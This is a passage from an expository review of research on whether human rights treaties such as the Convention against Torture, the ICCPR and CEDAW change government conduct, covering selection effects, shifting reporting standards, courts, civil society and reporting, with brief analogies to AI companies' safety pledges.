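Ratifiers of the worldwide treaties had better records than non-ratifiers, but for torture the difference was tiny. Ratifiers of the regional torture treaties had worse records than eligible neighbours that had not joined. Hathaway (2003), restating her findings for general readers, listed Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the ratifiers of the Convention against Torture (CAT) with documented and horrific abuses.

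The worst offenders also joined in large numbers. Parties to the Genocide Convention accounted for about half of the country-years without genocide and 47% of those in which a government killed between 64,000 and 128,000 people. But the worse a country's torture, the less likely it was to have accepted the optional article of the CAT that lets other states file complaints. Countries that had accepted it averaged 2.06 on the torture scale, against 2.85 for the rest. The signing game would predict this if the article made a penalty even slightly more likely.

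None of this shows what the treaties changed. When Hathaway added the control factors, the ICCPR's advantage disappeared, and so did that of the CAT's complaints article. States that accepted the article tortured less, but apparently no less than their other characteristics would have predicted. For most of the worldwide treaties, she found no statistically significant relationship in either direction. The exceptions were the Genocide Convention and the CAT, whose ratifiers had worse genocide and torture scores, respectively, than expected. The genocide result appeared only when the model included a constant for each country, and the torture result only when the model left those constants out.

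The second result is therefore more likely to reflect which countries ratified the CAT than anything that happened afterwards. The regional treaties gave more negative results. Ratification of the inter-American torture convention, for example, was associated with more torture than expected whether or not the model included country constants. A regional treaty seemed to help in two cases, but the finding disappeared when Hathaway changed the details of the model.

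Full democracies, which made up about 18% of the data, did somewhat better. Those that ratified the women's convention had more women in parliament than expected, and those that accepted the ICCPR's individual complaints procedure had more civil liberty. But full democracies that ratified the CAT had worse torture scores than expected. Most of the positive results disappeared when Hathaway widened the group to include less complete democracies.

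She suggested why ratification might make things worse. A government under pressure to stop torturing can ratify a treaty instead, and if its critics accept this as progress, the pressure eases and the torture continues. But she did not claim to have shown that this happens, and the explanation did not apply to most of her results, which showed no effect.

A study like this might also find no effect for less damning reasons. Police forces used to beating suspects keep doing so under new ministers, and a country's score in one year was among the best predictors of its score in the next. Western governments and campaigning organisations also criticise abusers whether or not they have ratified. If the treaties have strengthened that criticism everywhere, they may have improved conduct in ratifying and non-ratifying countries alike, and a comparison between the two would not show the improvement.

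### The objection of Goodman and Jinks

Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, two American legal scholars, challenged Hathaway's inference in 2003. They argued that ratification is one step in a longer process by which a state adopts a treaty's norms. A government may reform its police before ratifying, to prepare for compliance, or its courts may begin to apply the treaty only years later. Treating the early reforms as part of the baseline would understate the treaty's effect. They also argued that joining a treaty may open a country to more scrutiny, so recorded abuse could rise while actual abuse stayed the same or fell.

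Hathaway replied in the same issue of the journal, and she had already addressed the point about scrutiny in her original article. Her results were similar across subjects for which she had used different sources. When the State Department's reports mentioned a ratification, they seemed to treat the country more gently for a short time. If closer scrutiny were the explanation, ratifiers should also have looked worse under nearly every treaty, but they looked worse mainly on torture and genocide and under regional treaties.

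Hathaway's second reason is direct evidence, but it covers only the period just after ratification, and a country may take longer than that to open up. The third is less convincing for torture, which happens in secret, so greater openness should reveal more of it than of, say, a shortage of women in parliament. She also conceded that governments with worse practices might be more inclined to ratify, which could produce the same correlation even if the treaties had no effect. She knew of statistical corrections for this but could not find a suitable variable to apply one.

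The claim that treaties make abuse worse is therefore the least secure of her findings. The lack of a visible improvement is harder to dismiss. Better reporting of abuse could have hidden an improvement, but anyone arguing this would still need evidence that the improvement occurred.

### Fifteen years after ratification

Two studies in 2005 kept the basic design but tested whether the effect depended on the country. In one of them, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui described the gap between ratification and practice as decoupling, in which governments adopt a commitment for show. Like Hathaway, they used the number of years since ratification, and they found no sign that the main UN treaties worked better over time. But links to international civil society were often associated with improvement where the law alone had failed.

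Eric Neumayer likewise found that ratification rarely had an effect by itself. It tended to be associated with better conduct the more democratic a country was, or the more international organisations its citizens took part in. In very autocratic countries with weak civil society, it had no effect or was associated with more abuse. However, he looked at conduct in the same year as ratification, which left little time for a police force to change.

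In their 2007 study, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tried to test the treaties more fairly. They and Hathaway had previously counted the years since ratification, assuming that any benefit builds up steadily, but a government might do nothing for a decade and then reform suddenly. The new study also focused on the governments that most needed to change, rather than the average signer. Its panel covered 182 states from 1976 to 2003. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui classed a state as a repressor if it scored 3 or worse on the physical integrity scale when it ratified the ICCPR or the CAT.

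They first looked at conduct in all states one year after ratification and found no detectable effect from either treaty. Their coefficients imply that a country that had ratified the CAT had 0.99 times the odds of being in a worse category of abuse, compared with a country that had not. For the ICCPR, the figure was 1.02. A civil war, by comparison, multiplied the odds by 5.6.

These estimates are close to 1 but imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the CAT runs from about 0.66 to 1.50, so the data are compatible with the treaty having lowered the odds of worse abuse by a third or raised them by half.

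Restricting the sample to states that were repressive when they ratified made little difference. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui then tested longer delays, up to 15 years after ratification, and found no statistically significant effect of either treaty. They also estimated that a state at level 5, the worst, had about a 50% chance of moving to a better level, whether it had ratified the CAT, the ICCPR or neither. They noted that ratification might still prevent some states from getting worse. This last estimate could not detect such an effect, because states at level 5 were already in the worst category.

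The result counts against one part of the managerial view, Chayes and Chayes's suggestion that human rights are an extreme case of the delay between making a promise and keeping it. If repressive governments needed only time, 15 years should have produced some visible progress. The other part of their argument, that governments need money and expertise, is harder to judge from these data because the study did not compare states that received such help with states that did not.

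Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui doubted that persuasion would achieve much. They believed that the leaders of very repressive states use terror deliberately, gain power and wealth from it, and can ignore a committee that cannot punish them. Even a leader who wants to stop may face resistance from officials used to the old methods. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui also reported that giving the international bodies more legal authority had not made reform much more likely.

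### What an average of zero can hide

An average effect of zero can mean that a treaty changed nothing anywhere, or that it helped in some countries and did nothing, or harm, in others. In their analysis of all states, for example, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui let the effect of each treaty vary with a country's level of democracy, scored from −10 for the most autocratic states to 10 for the most democratic. For the ICCPR, the estimated effect in log-odds was −0.048 − 0.073 × the democracy score.

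| Democracy score | Coefficient for the ICCPR | Odds of a worse category, compared with not ratifying |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.68 | 2.0 times |
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.95 times |
| 10 | −0.78 | 0.46 times |

Ratification was associated with about half the odds of worse abuse in the most democratic states and about twice the odds in the most autocratic. There was almost no difference in states between these extremes, and the opposite associations cancelled out in the model that left out democracy. The estimates for the two extremes are rough because the model assumes that the effect changes linearly with the level of democracy, and they do not prove that the treaty caused the difference. The estimated effect of the CAT was close to zero at every level of democracy.

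Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that neither democracy nor civil society made the treaties effective in states that were repressive when they ratified. It seems fairer to say that they found no clear benefit for these states but did not rule one out. The ICCPR's effect still improved with democracy in this group, by 0.046 per point instead of 0.073, but the sample was 40% smaller and the estimate was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for civil society also suggested improvement and was borderline significant.

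Results also differ by treaty. The political scientist Beth Simmons examined a wider range of outcomes in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Across all countries, she found little average effect of the CAT on torture, and the improvement she did find was concentrated in countries with some experience of democracy but no stable democratic system. Countries that ratified the women's convention (CEDAW), by contrast, tended to make progress on girls' schooling and access to contraception.

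Daniel Hill reported a similar contrast in 2010, after matching ratifiers with comparable countries that had not ratified. Conduct was worse than expected among parties to the CAT and the ICCPR, but women's rights were better than expected among parties to CEDAW.

This result counts slightly against the view that treaties fail because they are vague, since CEDAW's duties are among the vaguest. But a government can make progress on a vague promise and still fall well short of it, as Japan did. The risk to a government's hold on power may also matter. A government can open schools to girls without endangering that hold, whereas a dictator who gives up torture may lose a means of staying in power. If so, ratification changes conduct more readily when the change poses little threat to the government.

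### Treaties in other fields

Many kinds of treaty, not only those on human rights, have had disappointing results. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues synthesized 224 studies of treaties in many fields and conducted a meta-analysis of the 82 they judged to be of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not.

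Hoffman and colleagues also asked which design features might make treaties work better. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to do so. This fits the fact that trade partners can retaliate against a breach, which is hardly possible for the other parties to a human rights treaty.

The finding needs careful interpretation because states choose which treaties to join, and those that accept strong enforcement may already have meant to comply. That seems true of the states that accepted the Convention against Torture's article on complaints between states, though such complaints are too weak a form of enforcement to show the effect of a serious penalty.

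| Study | Treaties | Average effect of ratification | Where the effect differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hathaway, 2002 | Genocide Convention, CAT, ICCPR, women's political rights, five regional treaties | Mostly none, sometimes worse | Full democracies: better under some treaties, worse under the CAT |
| Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005 | Main UN treaties | No improvement | Better with links to international civil society |
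| Neumayer, 2005 | Several worldwide and regional treaties | Rarely any | Better with democracy or civil society, none or worse in closed autocracies |
| Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2007 | CAT, ICCPR | None detected | ICCPR: better in democracies, no clear benefit among repressors |
| Simmons, 2009 | Several, including CAT and CEDAW | Little for the CAT, better for CEDAW | CAT: better in partly democratic countries |
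| Hill, 2010 | CAT, ICCPR, CEDAW | Worse for the CAT and ICCPR, better for CEDAW | Differs by treaty |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 2022 | Treaties in many fields | Mostly none outside trade and finance | Possibly better with enforcement |

If AI pledges work like human rights treaties, companies that sign should on average improve their conduct no more than similar companies that do not sign. Some signers may still improve, most likely where others press them to and the change does not threaten their business.

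## How selection and changing standards distort the measured gap

Ratifiers can have better records than other states even when a treaty has done nothing. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, each is scored for abuse from 0 to 100. Fifty respect rights and score 20, and 80% of them ratify a treaty. The other fifty are abusive and score 60, and 40% of them ratify. Ratifiers then average about 33 and non-ratifiers average 50, although the treaty has not changed any state's score.

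| | Ratify | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-respecting states (score 20) | 40 | 10 |
| Abusive states (score 60) | 20 | 30 |
| Average score | 33 | 50 |

Ratifiers score 17 points better even though no state changed its conduct. This gap is a selection effect, a difference between ratifiers and non-ratifiers that existed before any state ratified.

Selection can also make a useful treaty look harmful. Swapping the two ratification rates, so that abusive states are more likely to join, gives ratifiers an average score of 47 and other states 30. If the treaty then lowers every ratifier's score by 5 points, ratifiers average 42 and still look worse. Similar selection may explain the poor torture scores that Hathaway found among parties to the Convention against Torture (CAT).

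A researcher who knew which group each state belonged to could compare states within the same group and estimate the treaty's effect correctly. The panel studies try to do this with control factors and country constants, but these fail when the difference between states is both hidden and changing. Suppose a new justice minister who dislikes torture reforms the police and pushes for ratification in the same year. The country's wealth, wars and form of government do not change, so the equation counts the effect of the minister's reforms as an effect of the treaty.

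### Constraining or screening

The best-known dispute about this problem concerns currency controls. When members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, they promise not to restrict payments such as a firm's purchase of foreign currency for imports. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that members that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She argued that the promise itself deterred restrictions, because a government that broke it would lose credibility with the markets.

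In reply, von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether the article had changed how these governments behaved or only selected those that would have behaved that way anyway. Using Simmons's data on up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997, she found that the share of signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in about the four years before they signed. IMF officials encourage this sequence by first pressing a member to lift its restrictions and usually urging it to accept the article only once it has done so.

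To correct for selection, von Stein used one equation to predict whether a state signs and two more to predict whether it restricts payments, one for signers and one for non-signers. If states that sign more readily than predicted also restrict payments less than predicted, some unmeasured factor, such as a real commitment to open markets, probably explains both. Among signers, the correlation between these two departures from prediction was −0.53, a fairly strong sign of such a factor. She then predicted the average non-signer's conduct twice, once with each group's equation. In the first year after a state lifted its restrictions, signing lowered the chance of new ones by 13 percentage points. By the second year, the effect had almost vanished.

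On this reading, markets can learn something true about a country from its signature, mainly because joining is demanding. Signing is then closer to sinking costs than to tying hands. Human rights treaties have no comparable entry test, since the UN accepts ratifications from governments whose police routinely torture people. The CAT should therefore screen its members much less effectively than Article VIII.

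Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. The governments that sign are mostly those that expect to comply, and having signed may then keep them from violating the treaty when a crisis gives them reason to. A government might also lift restrictions early because it plans to sign, in which case the treaty is partly responsible for a change that came before the signature. Von Stein had anticipated this objection and pointed out that states complied best in the year they signed and less well afterward, which is not what we would expect from states trying to protect a reputation.

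The technical objections weakened von Stein's result more. One variable in her signing equation marked the years after a state had signed, so it predicted a signature perfectly, which leaves an equation of this type with no valid solution. Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model assuming no hidden selection. For states one year past their last restriction, Simmons's original method gave an effect of 26 points, while von Stein's model gave 16 points without hidden selection and 13 with it. Most of the drop therefore came from other modelling choices, such as how to account for the passage of time.

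Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, the method that Hill later applied to human rights treaties. They compared 66 states in the years around their signatures with 1,634 six-year periods from other states' histories, looking for close matches. Most of these periods were poor matches, because the average signer had a 43% chance of signing, based on its measured characteristics, and the average candidate had a 2% chance. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the signers, depending on how they filled in missing data, and estimated that signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by 24 percentage points.

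That is close to Simmons's first estimate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 43 points, which includes von Stein's 13. Matching also balances only what researchers can measure. Simmons and Hopkins tried to measure political will through proxies such as membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital. Readers who doubt that these proxies capture political will have no reason to accept the result.

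### Reading a state's preferences from its other treaties

In human rights research, Lupu's *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013) looked for those traces in the other treaties a state had joined. Political scientists use roll-call votes to estimate where legislators stand, placing those who vote alike close together. Lupu treated joining a treaty as a kind of vote. He used a state's wider treaty record to estimate what sort of commitments it favoured, and so how likely it was to join a particular human rights treaty. He then compared states that had joined with states that had been about equally likely to join but had not.

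Parties to the women's convention (CEDAW) respected women's rights significantly more than the non-parties they were matched with. Joining the CAT or the civil and political rights covenant (ICCPR) showed no significant effect on conduct. For these two treaties, better information about states' preferences thus seems to have removed the apparent harm in Hill's results without revealing a benefit.

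Lupu's approach improves on matching by wealth and type of government because it uses evidence about what governments want. But it measures their preference for joining treaties, not whether they intend to comply, so it can't distinguish a government that joins every treaty out of conviction from one that joins every treaty for show.

### When observers look harder

All these comparisons assume that the scores for abuse are accurate. By early 2013, 153 states had joined the CAT, yet Hug and Wegmann noted in *Complying with human rights* (2013) that the world's average CIRI score for respect for physical integrity was about the same in 2009 as in 1981. Either very little had improved in almost thirty years, or the scores didn't reflect the improvement.

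Recorded abuses can rise while actual abuses fall if outsiders discover a larger share of them. Suppose the true number of abuses in a country falls from 60 to 50, while the share that outsiders discover rises from 50% to 70%. The recorded number rises by a sixth, from 30 to 35, even though the true number has fallen by a sixth.

Fariss (2014) argued in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that a changing standard of accountability had hidden a worldwide improvement in human rights. By this he meant that the organisations that monitor abuse expect more of governments than they used to. They also have better information and more local partners. In the 1960s and 1970s, Guatemalan agents often made opponents disappear, but Amnesty International, which then concentrated on political prisoners, did not document the practice until 1976. The US State Department's account of torture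 in Guatemala was far longer and more detailed in 2001 than in 1981. CIRI's researchers graded the country's torture as more severe in 2001 than in 1991, perhaps because of the extra detail.

Definitions have widened too. In 1999, in a case against France, the European Court of Human Rights said it could in future classify as torture some acts that it had previously called inhuman and degrading treatment. Even under the same grading rules, grades can become harsher if the reports they are based on have changed.

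### How Fariss's model works

Fariss's solution was to treat each country's respect for physical integrity in each year as a latent variable, a quantity that cannot be observed directly. Fariss estimated it from thirteen existing indicators, much as an examiner estimates a student's ability from answers to questions of differing difficulty.

Eight of the indicators are grades based on annual human rights reports, including Hathaway's torture scale. The other five record extreme events, such as genocides, mass killings and political executions. Each indicator has thresholds that separate its categories. In simplified form, a country gets the better of two grades if

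respect + chance variation > threshold

The model also assumes that a country's respect for human rights in one year is probably close to what it was the year before. A computer then finds combinations of hidden values and thresholds that fit all thirteen indicators well, and the spread among those combinations shows how uncertain each estimate is.

Fariss compared two versions of a model, one with all thresholds fixed and one in which the thresholds for the eight report-based grades can change from year to year while those for the five event records stay fixed. Suppose the threshold for a better torture grade rose from 0.5 in 1985 to 1.5 in 2005. A country whose respect for human rights rose from 0 to 1 over that period would get the worse grade in both years, so its grades alone would show no progress. But if its killings fell over the same period, stricter reporting can explain the unchanged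 grade in the second version.

Fariss's argument depends on the event records being a consistent baseline. He trusts them because their compilers revise them when new evidence about the past emerges, whereas nobody revises old State Department reports, such as the one for 1985.

Average respect stayed roughly flat when thresholds were fixed but improved when they were allowed to move. Fariss then related both sets of scores to ratification, controlling for democracy, income and population. Parties to the CAT looked worse than expected on the fixed-threshold scores and better than expected on the moving-threshold scores. In 2018 he extended the test to the six main UN human rights treaties and found generally positive associations.

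The reversal happens because states joined these treaties gradually and almost never left, so most country-years under a treaty are recent. If reports become stricter over time, recent years look worse than they were, which makes the treaty look worse too. Correcting for this makes recent years and the treaty look better, but it would do the same for anything else that spread over the same decades.

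### Two challenges to the good news

David Cingranelli, a co-creator of the CIRI scores, and Mikhail Filippov challenged the correction in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). They argued that Fariss's model gives heavy weight to rare mass killings and little to common abuses such as torture and political imprisonment. When they replaced the indicators of lesser abuses with random numbers, the model still produced the same improving trend. The improvement disappeared when they let all the indicators have a similar influence.

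Fariss replied in 2019 that they had "provided little evidence" that standards had stayed the same or that human rights were not improving. He also argued that they had misread the claim, which was about how monitors write their reports, not how academics score them. Later work supports him on that point. Daniel Arnon, Peter Haschke and Baekkwan Park analysed the language of the reports by computer and ran an experiment on the people who score them. They concluded in 2023 that the scores had drifted because of the monitoring and reporting, not the scorers.

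The random-number test is still a problem for Fariss. Because only the event records had fixed thresholds, his model had to take its long-run trend largely from them. The worldwide improvement is therefore chiefly a decline in mass killing, and the model assumes that lesser abuses declined with it. But a government can stop massacring villagers and still beat prisoners. It may even turn to methods that attract less attention than massacres. So reporting could have become stricter even if everyday torture has not fallen as much as the corrected scores imply.

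The second challenge is that even if conduct improved, treaties may not have caused it. Chilton and Posner pointed out in *Treaties and Human Rights* (2018) that Fariss's scores began to rise in the 1970s, before the CAT existed. When they plotted average conduct for the ten years before and after ratification, several measures were already improving beforehand, and none seemed to improve faster afterwards.

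They then tested seven pairings of a treaty with a measure of conduct, using both CIRI's and Fariss's scores. When they simply compared country-years with and without ratification, conduct was better with ratification in five of the seven pairings. They next applied five standard adjustments for slow change, such as giving every country its own trend. Only five of the resulting 35 estimates were positive and statistically significant at the lenient 10% level, and chance alone would produce about two.

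To test whether even those five results were meaningful, Chilton and Posner randomly shuffled the real ratification years among countries 1,000 times for each estimate. If a treaty matters, a country's true ratification date should predict its conduct better than another country's date. In four of the five cases, more than a tenth of the shuffled sets gave a result at least as extreme as the real one. The exception was CEDAW's association with women's political rights, which would have failed a stricter 5% test. They also found that Fariss's scores, which measure repression, rise with ratification of treaties on unrelated subjects, as would be expected if both simply increased over time.

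These tests are strong evidence against reading Fariss's positive association as an effect of the treaties, but weaker evidence that treaties achieve nothing. Goodman and Jinks's point about reforms made before ratification also applies here. A model that removes each country's own trend can also remove a benefit that builds up slowly. Chilton and Posner used deliberately simple models and did not examine whether treaties work better in some kinds of countries than in others.

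### How uncertain the gap remains

Nobody knows what share of abuses outsiders discover, and different plausible guesses can lead to opposite conclusions. In the example above, if observers now find 70% of abuses, the 35 they recorded imply that 50 occurred, which is 10 fewer than before. If they still find only half, 70 occurred, which is 10 more than before.

Uneven scrutiny is even harder to correct. Suppose true abuse falls from 60 to 50 in each of two countries, but only one has ratified a treaty. The reports and visits that follow ratification raise the share of abuses discovered there to 70%, compared with 60% in the other country. The records then show 35 abuses in the country that ratified and 30 in the one that did not. Fariss's moving thresholds cannot correct this because they change by year but are the same for all countries. Goodman and Jinks's objection that joining a treaty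 may expose a state to closer inspection therefore still applies after his correction.

The evidence is most consistent for CEDAW. Hill and Lupu both found a benefit after matching, and its result was the only one to survive Chilton and Posner's shuffling, though barely. For the CAT, the estimated effect ranges from harmful to helpful depending on the scores and the model, and no method has settled which estimate is right. This dispute is about averages and trends, so it casts no doubt on findings such as the UN committee's on Egypt, which did not depend on scores being comparable across countries or decades.

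If AI pledges follow the same pattern, much of any difference in safety practice between companies that sign and companies that don't will predate the pledges. Outsiders may also rate signers lower as scrutiny increases, even if the companies' conduct improves.

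## Courts, civil society and reporting as conditions for compliance

No UN committee can force a government to stop torturing people, and other governments rarely try. If ratifying a treaty changes how a country behaves, it is probably because people there use the treaty. Simmons (2009), in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, developed the best-known theory of how they do so, and later studies have tested which courts, leaders and officials make this possible.

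### Three ways to use a treaty at home

Simmons describes three ways ratification can lead to compliance. It can change the legislative agenda by raising a subject the government would otherwise have left alone. Japan, for example, changed its nationality law because it wanted to join the women's convention (CEDAW). Ratification can also help litigation by giving lawyers a new text to cite, which judges in some countries can apply directly. And it can lead people to mobilise, because a group looks less radical when it demands something the government has already promised.

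This works only if the promise is explicit. Customary international law also forbids torture, but Simmons argues that it raises weaker expectations than a precise text the government chose to accept.

To mobilise, people also need something to gain and some chance of gaining it. Simmons (2012) describes this as the expected value of mobilising in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*. Citizens of a stable democracy can make their government listen, but they already have most of the rights in the treaties. In a stable autocracy, people lack those rights, but their protests are likely to fail, as they did in Tiananmen Square.

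To use invented numbers, suppose success is worth 2 to people in a democracy and they have an 80% chance of it. Mobilising then has an expected value of 1.6. In a dictatorship, success might be worth 10 but have only a 5% chance, which gives 0.5. In a country between the two, success might be worth 6 and have a 40% chance, which gives 2.4. Simmons therefore expects treaties to matter most in partial democracies and countries in transition.

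Other researchers have found signs of the separate routes. Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink found much more domestic human rights litigation in countries that had made specific treaty commitments. Thania Sanchez found that joining the Convention against Torture (CAT) led many but not all Latin American countries to change their laws. Simmons, Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg compared 549 national constitutions with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). Constitutions written after ratification resembled the covenant more than the same countries' earlier ones had, and this increase was larger than in countries that had not ratified.

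### Chile before and after Pinochet

Chile is one of four countries that Simmons studied in detail. General Augusto Pinochet took power there in 1973, and his security forces tortured tens of thousands of people. Lawyers working for the Catholic Church petitioned the courts on behalf of thousands of detainees, but judges rejected nearly all the petitions.

Pinochet's government ratified the CAT on 30 September 1988, five days before a referendum on whether he should remain in power. This fits Simmons's finding that autocratic governments were more likely to ratify towards the end of their hold on power, perhaps to appease people at home. She uses the term "strategic ratifiers" for governments that ratify without meaning to comply. They accept an uncertain future risk in return for an immediate benefit, and she argues that they sometimes misjudge the risk.

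After Pinochet lost the referendum, a 1989 constitutional amendment required every state body to respect the rights in treaties Chile had ratified. The elected government that took office in 1990 withdrew a reservation that had protected soldiers whose superiors insisted on an unlawful order. In 1998, parliament made torture a specific crime and ended the police's power to arrest people merely on suspicion. Victims' lawyers cited international law against the amnesty the military had granted itself, and the Supreme Court began to accept such arguments. In 2006, a judge charged Pinochet with torture a few weeks before Pinochet died.

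All three routes are visible in this history, but it is uncertain how much the treaty contributed. Torture declined largely because the regime that had ordered it was gone. The legal scholar Ruti Teitel pointed out that changes in Chilean court rulings also depended on earlier decisions of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Simmons accepts that a fuller theory would include regional courts, though she thinks they matter most when people inside the country take up their rulings.

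### Courts that governments obey

Litigation is useful only if judges are willing to rule against the government and the government then obeys. Powell and Staton (2009), in *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violation*, call a judiciary that meets both conditions effective. In their model, a state decides whether to ratify a treaty and whether to repress a citizen who may threaten it. It suffers international embarrassment if it stays out of the treaty, or if it joins and a victim then exposes it in court. The victim sues only if

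chance that the courts are effective × recoverable loss > cost of suing

If a torture victim could recover 20 and suing would cost her 5, suing is worthwhile only if her chance of winning is more than one in four. When the chance is lower, nobody sues, so a threatened government can ratify the treaty, avoid embarrassment and keep torturing. When it is higher, a government facing a moderate threat ratifies and refrains from torture, while one facing a severe threat stays out of the treaty and tortures.

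Powell and Staton tested this on data from 1987 to 2000, estimating the joint probability that a state had ratified the CAT without reservations and practised torture. Because researchers had no direct worldwide measure of how effective courts were, Powell and Staton used five substitutes. The least obvious is the share of a country's money that people do not hold as cash. It serves as a measure of courts because people are more willing to use banks when they trust courts to enforce the banks' obligations.

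| Measure of the courts | Ratified and tortured at all: weak / effective courts | Ratified and tortured systematically: weak / effective courts |
|---|---|---|
| Money not held as cash | 88% / 76% | 63% / 44% |
| Expert rating of law and order | 88% / 72% | 68% / 49% |
| Judicial independence, Cingranelli and Richards | 66% / 60% | 29% / 21% |
| Judicial independence, Tate and Keith | 62% / 62% | 34% / 29% |
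| Judicial independence, Howard and Carey | 53% / 57% | 24% / 22% |

Systematic torture here means at least 50 reported cases in a year. Seven of the ten differences were statistically significant, all of them showing less of this behavior where courts were effective. But the sizes are uncertain. The confidence interval for the fall from 63% to 44% runs from 9 to 47 points.

The prediction that effective courts keep torturing states out of the convention did much worse, with only one of ten estimates clearly supporting it. In the separate equations, effective courts were consistently associated with less torture but had no consistent relationship with ratification. The study is therefore good evidence that courts restrain torture, but weaker evidence that they do so by enforcing the treaty, because the results would look the same if judges were protecting prisoners under national law instead.

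### Abuses that leave evidence

Even an effective court can act only on what someone can prove. Lupu (2013) argues in *Best Evidence* that courts therefore enforce some treaty promises better than others. When a government closes a newspaper or bans a march, the order itself is evidence. But torturers work in closed rooms, often leave no documents and may kill the only witness. Such crimes also require a higher standard of proof.

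The signing game used a single number, *p*, for the chance that outsiders detect a breach. For a court case, *p* is the product of the chances that a victim sues, that the court is willing to rule against the government, and that the evidence is sufficient. Suppose the first two chances are 60% and 70%. If the evidence is sufficient in 90% of censorship cases but only 10% of torture cases, *p* is about 0.38 for censorship and 0.04 for torture. With the game's penalty of 20, the expected penalty is about 7.6 for censorship and 0.8 for torture. A government that would save 4 by breaking either promise would therefore stop censoring but continue torturing.

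Lupu's results fit this argument. Joining the ICCPR significantly improved respect for freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion, but it did not reduce torture or the other abuses that the physical integrity scales cover. Studies that use only those scales may therefore have tested the covenant where courts were least able to enforce it.

### Protest, insecure leaders and weak states

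Simmons sees mobilisation as a source of pressure to comply, but it can also give a government a reason to repress. Ritter and Conrad (2013), in *Treaties, Tenure, and Torture*, argue that treaties encourage both protest and lawsuits, and that a leader's response depends on how secure he is in office. An insecure leader represses protest despite the legal risk because he fears it will bring him down. A secure leader has less to fear from protest and more reason to avoid the courts. In their data, joining the CAT was followed by better treatment under secure leaders but made no difference under insecure ones.

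Ritter and Conrad's result is hard to reconcile with Simmons's, since leaders in transitional countries are often insecure. Both findings can hold if the treaty works mainly in countries where the political system is still changing but the current leader is secure. Ritter and Conrad's result is also hard to reconcile with Hollyer and Rosendorff's theory, in which dictators join to show their opponents that they will keep repressing them despite the penalty. In that theory, however, the penalty is prosecution after a ruler has fallen, while in Ritter and Conrad's it comes from domestic courts while he still governs.

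In an interview with Social Work Today (2019) about a later book with Conrad, Ritter also argues that researchers should look at how treaties affect dissent as well as abuse. Suppose police torture 100 of 1,000 protesters before ratification and 100 of 2,000 afterwards. A score based on the total would show no effect, but each protester's risk has halved.

Governments can also attack the organisations that would hold them to a treaty. According to *Why Do Governments Restrict Civil Society After Treaty Ratification?*, a summary of research on such crackdowns, governments that have joined treaties and commit severe abuses restrict activists to avoid scrutiny. This suggests that they take the scrutiny seriously. Researchers cannot treat the strength of civil society as fixed, because ratification may itself lead a government to weaken it.

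Some governments want to comply but can't. In *Mind the Gap*, Cole (2015) examined whether a lack of capacity helps explain breaches of the ICCPR. The study used two-stage regression, a method meant to separate the effect of joining a treaty from the reasons for joining. States with effective bureaucracies complied better, which supports the managerial view that many breaches come from inability.

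Capacity is not enough by itself, as Egypt shows. Anaya Muñoz and Murdie argue in *The Will and the Way* that improvement requires both a capable state and leaders who want it. If they are right, technical help will achieve little where leaders rely on torture. Pressure will not achieve much either unless officials control the police.

### Reporting without sanctions

Under both the CAT and CEDAW, a state's first report is due a year after it joins, and later reports are due every four years. National and international organisations send the committees their own accounts, known as shadow reports, which often describe abuses that the government left out. After questioning the state's delegates, the committee makes recommendations, selects a few urgent ones, and asks for a written reply on those within one year under the CAT and usually two under CEDAW. The state's next report is supposed to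 explain what it has done about all the recommendations.

When the UN was drafting its convention against racial discrimination in 1965, countries including Sweden, the Netherlands and France considered reporting meaningless unless individuals could also complain (Creamer and Simmons 2019, *The Proof Is in the Process*). Many states, including Egypt, report late.

In separate studies of CEDAW and the CAT, Creamer and Simmons nevertheless found that reporting was associated with better conduct. They propose four reasons reporting might help even though the committees cannot punish anyone.

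Officials who repeatedly prepare reports and defend them before experts may come to accept the treaty's standards as their own. Reporting can also build capacity. A ministry that has to report how many people died in custody must start counting them, and may discover a problem it can fix. At home, the review gives campaigners, journalists and members of parliament a date to organise around and an official statement to quote back at the government. The committee's conclusions also make vague duties more precise, and lawmakers and judges can use these conclusions when they write or interpret national law.

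Repetition matters to each of these. Officials have little time to learn from a single report, and a government can more easily ignore a recommendation if nobody will ask about it again. But the reporting process depends on the same conditions as the rest of Simmons's theory. Where the government has jailed its critics, nobody inside the country may be able to write a shadow report or publicise the committee's conclusions.

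It is also hard to know how much of the improvement comes from reporting. In a 2015 article on the CAT, Creamer and Simmons found that states were more likely to report if their neighbours did, if they were committed to human rights and if they had capable institutions. Democracies, especially new ones, sent better reports. Such governments may both report conscientiously and reduce torture because they have already decided to reform.

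### Inspectors in prisons

Under the CAT's optional protocol, in force since 2006, a UN subcommittee can inspect places of detention instead of relying on a state's description of them. It can visit them in any state that has joined the protocol, without asking permission each time, and can interview detainees in private. Each of these states must also set up or designate a national body to make regular visits. Inspectors can find abuses that no victim has reported, and may deter guards who do not know when the next visit will come.

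The UN Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture cannot force a state to give it access. It suspended visits to Rwanda in 2017 and Australia in 2022 because of obstruction, and later cancelled the rest of both. Its reports are confidential unless the state agrees to publish them or refuses to cooperate. Confidentiality may persuade governments to let inspectors in, but it denies campaigners the evidence they would need to apply pressure.

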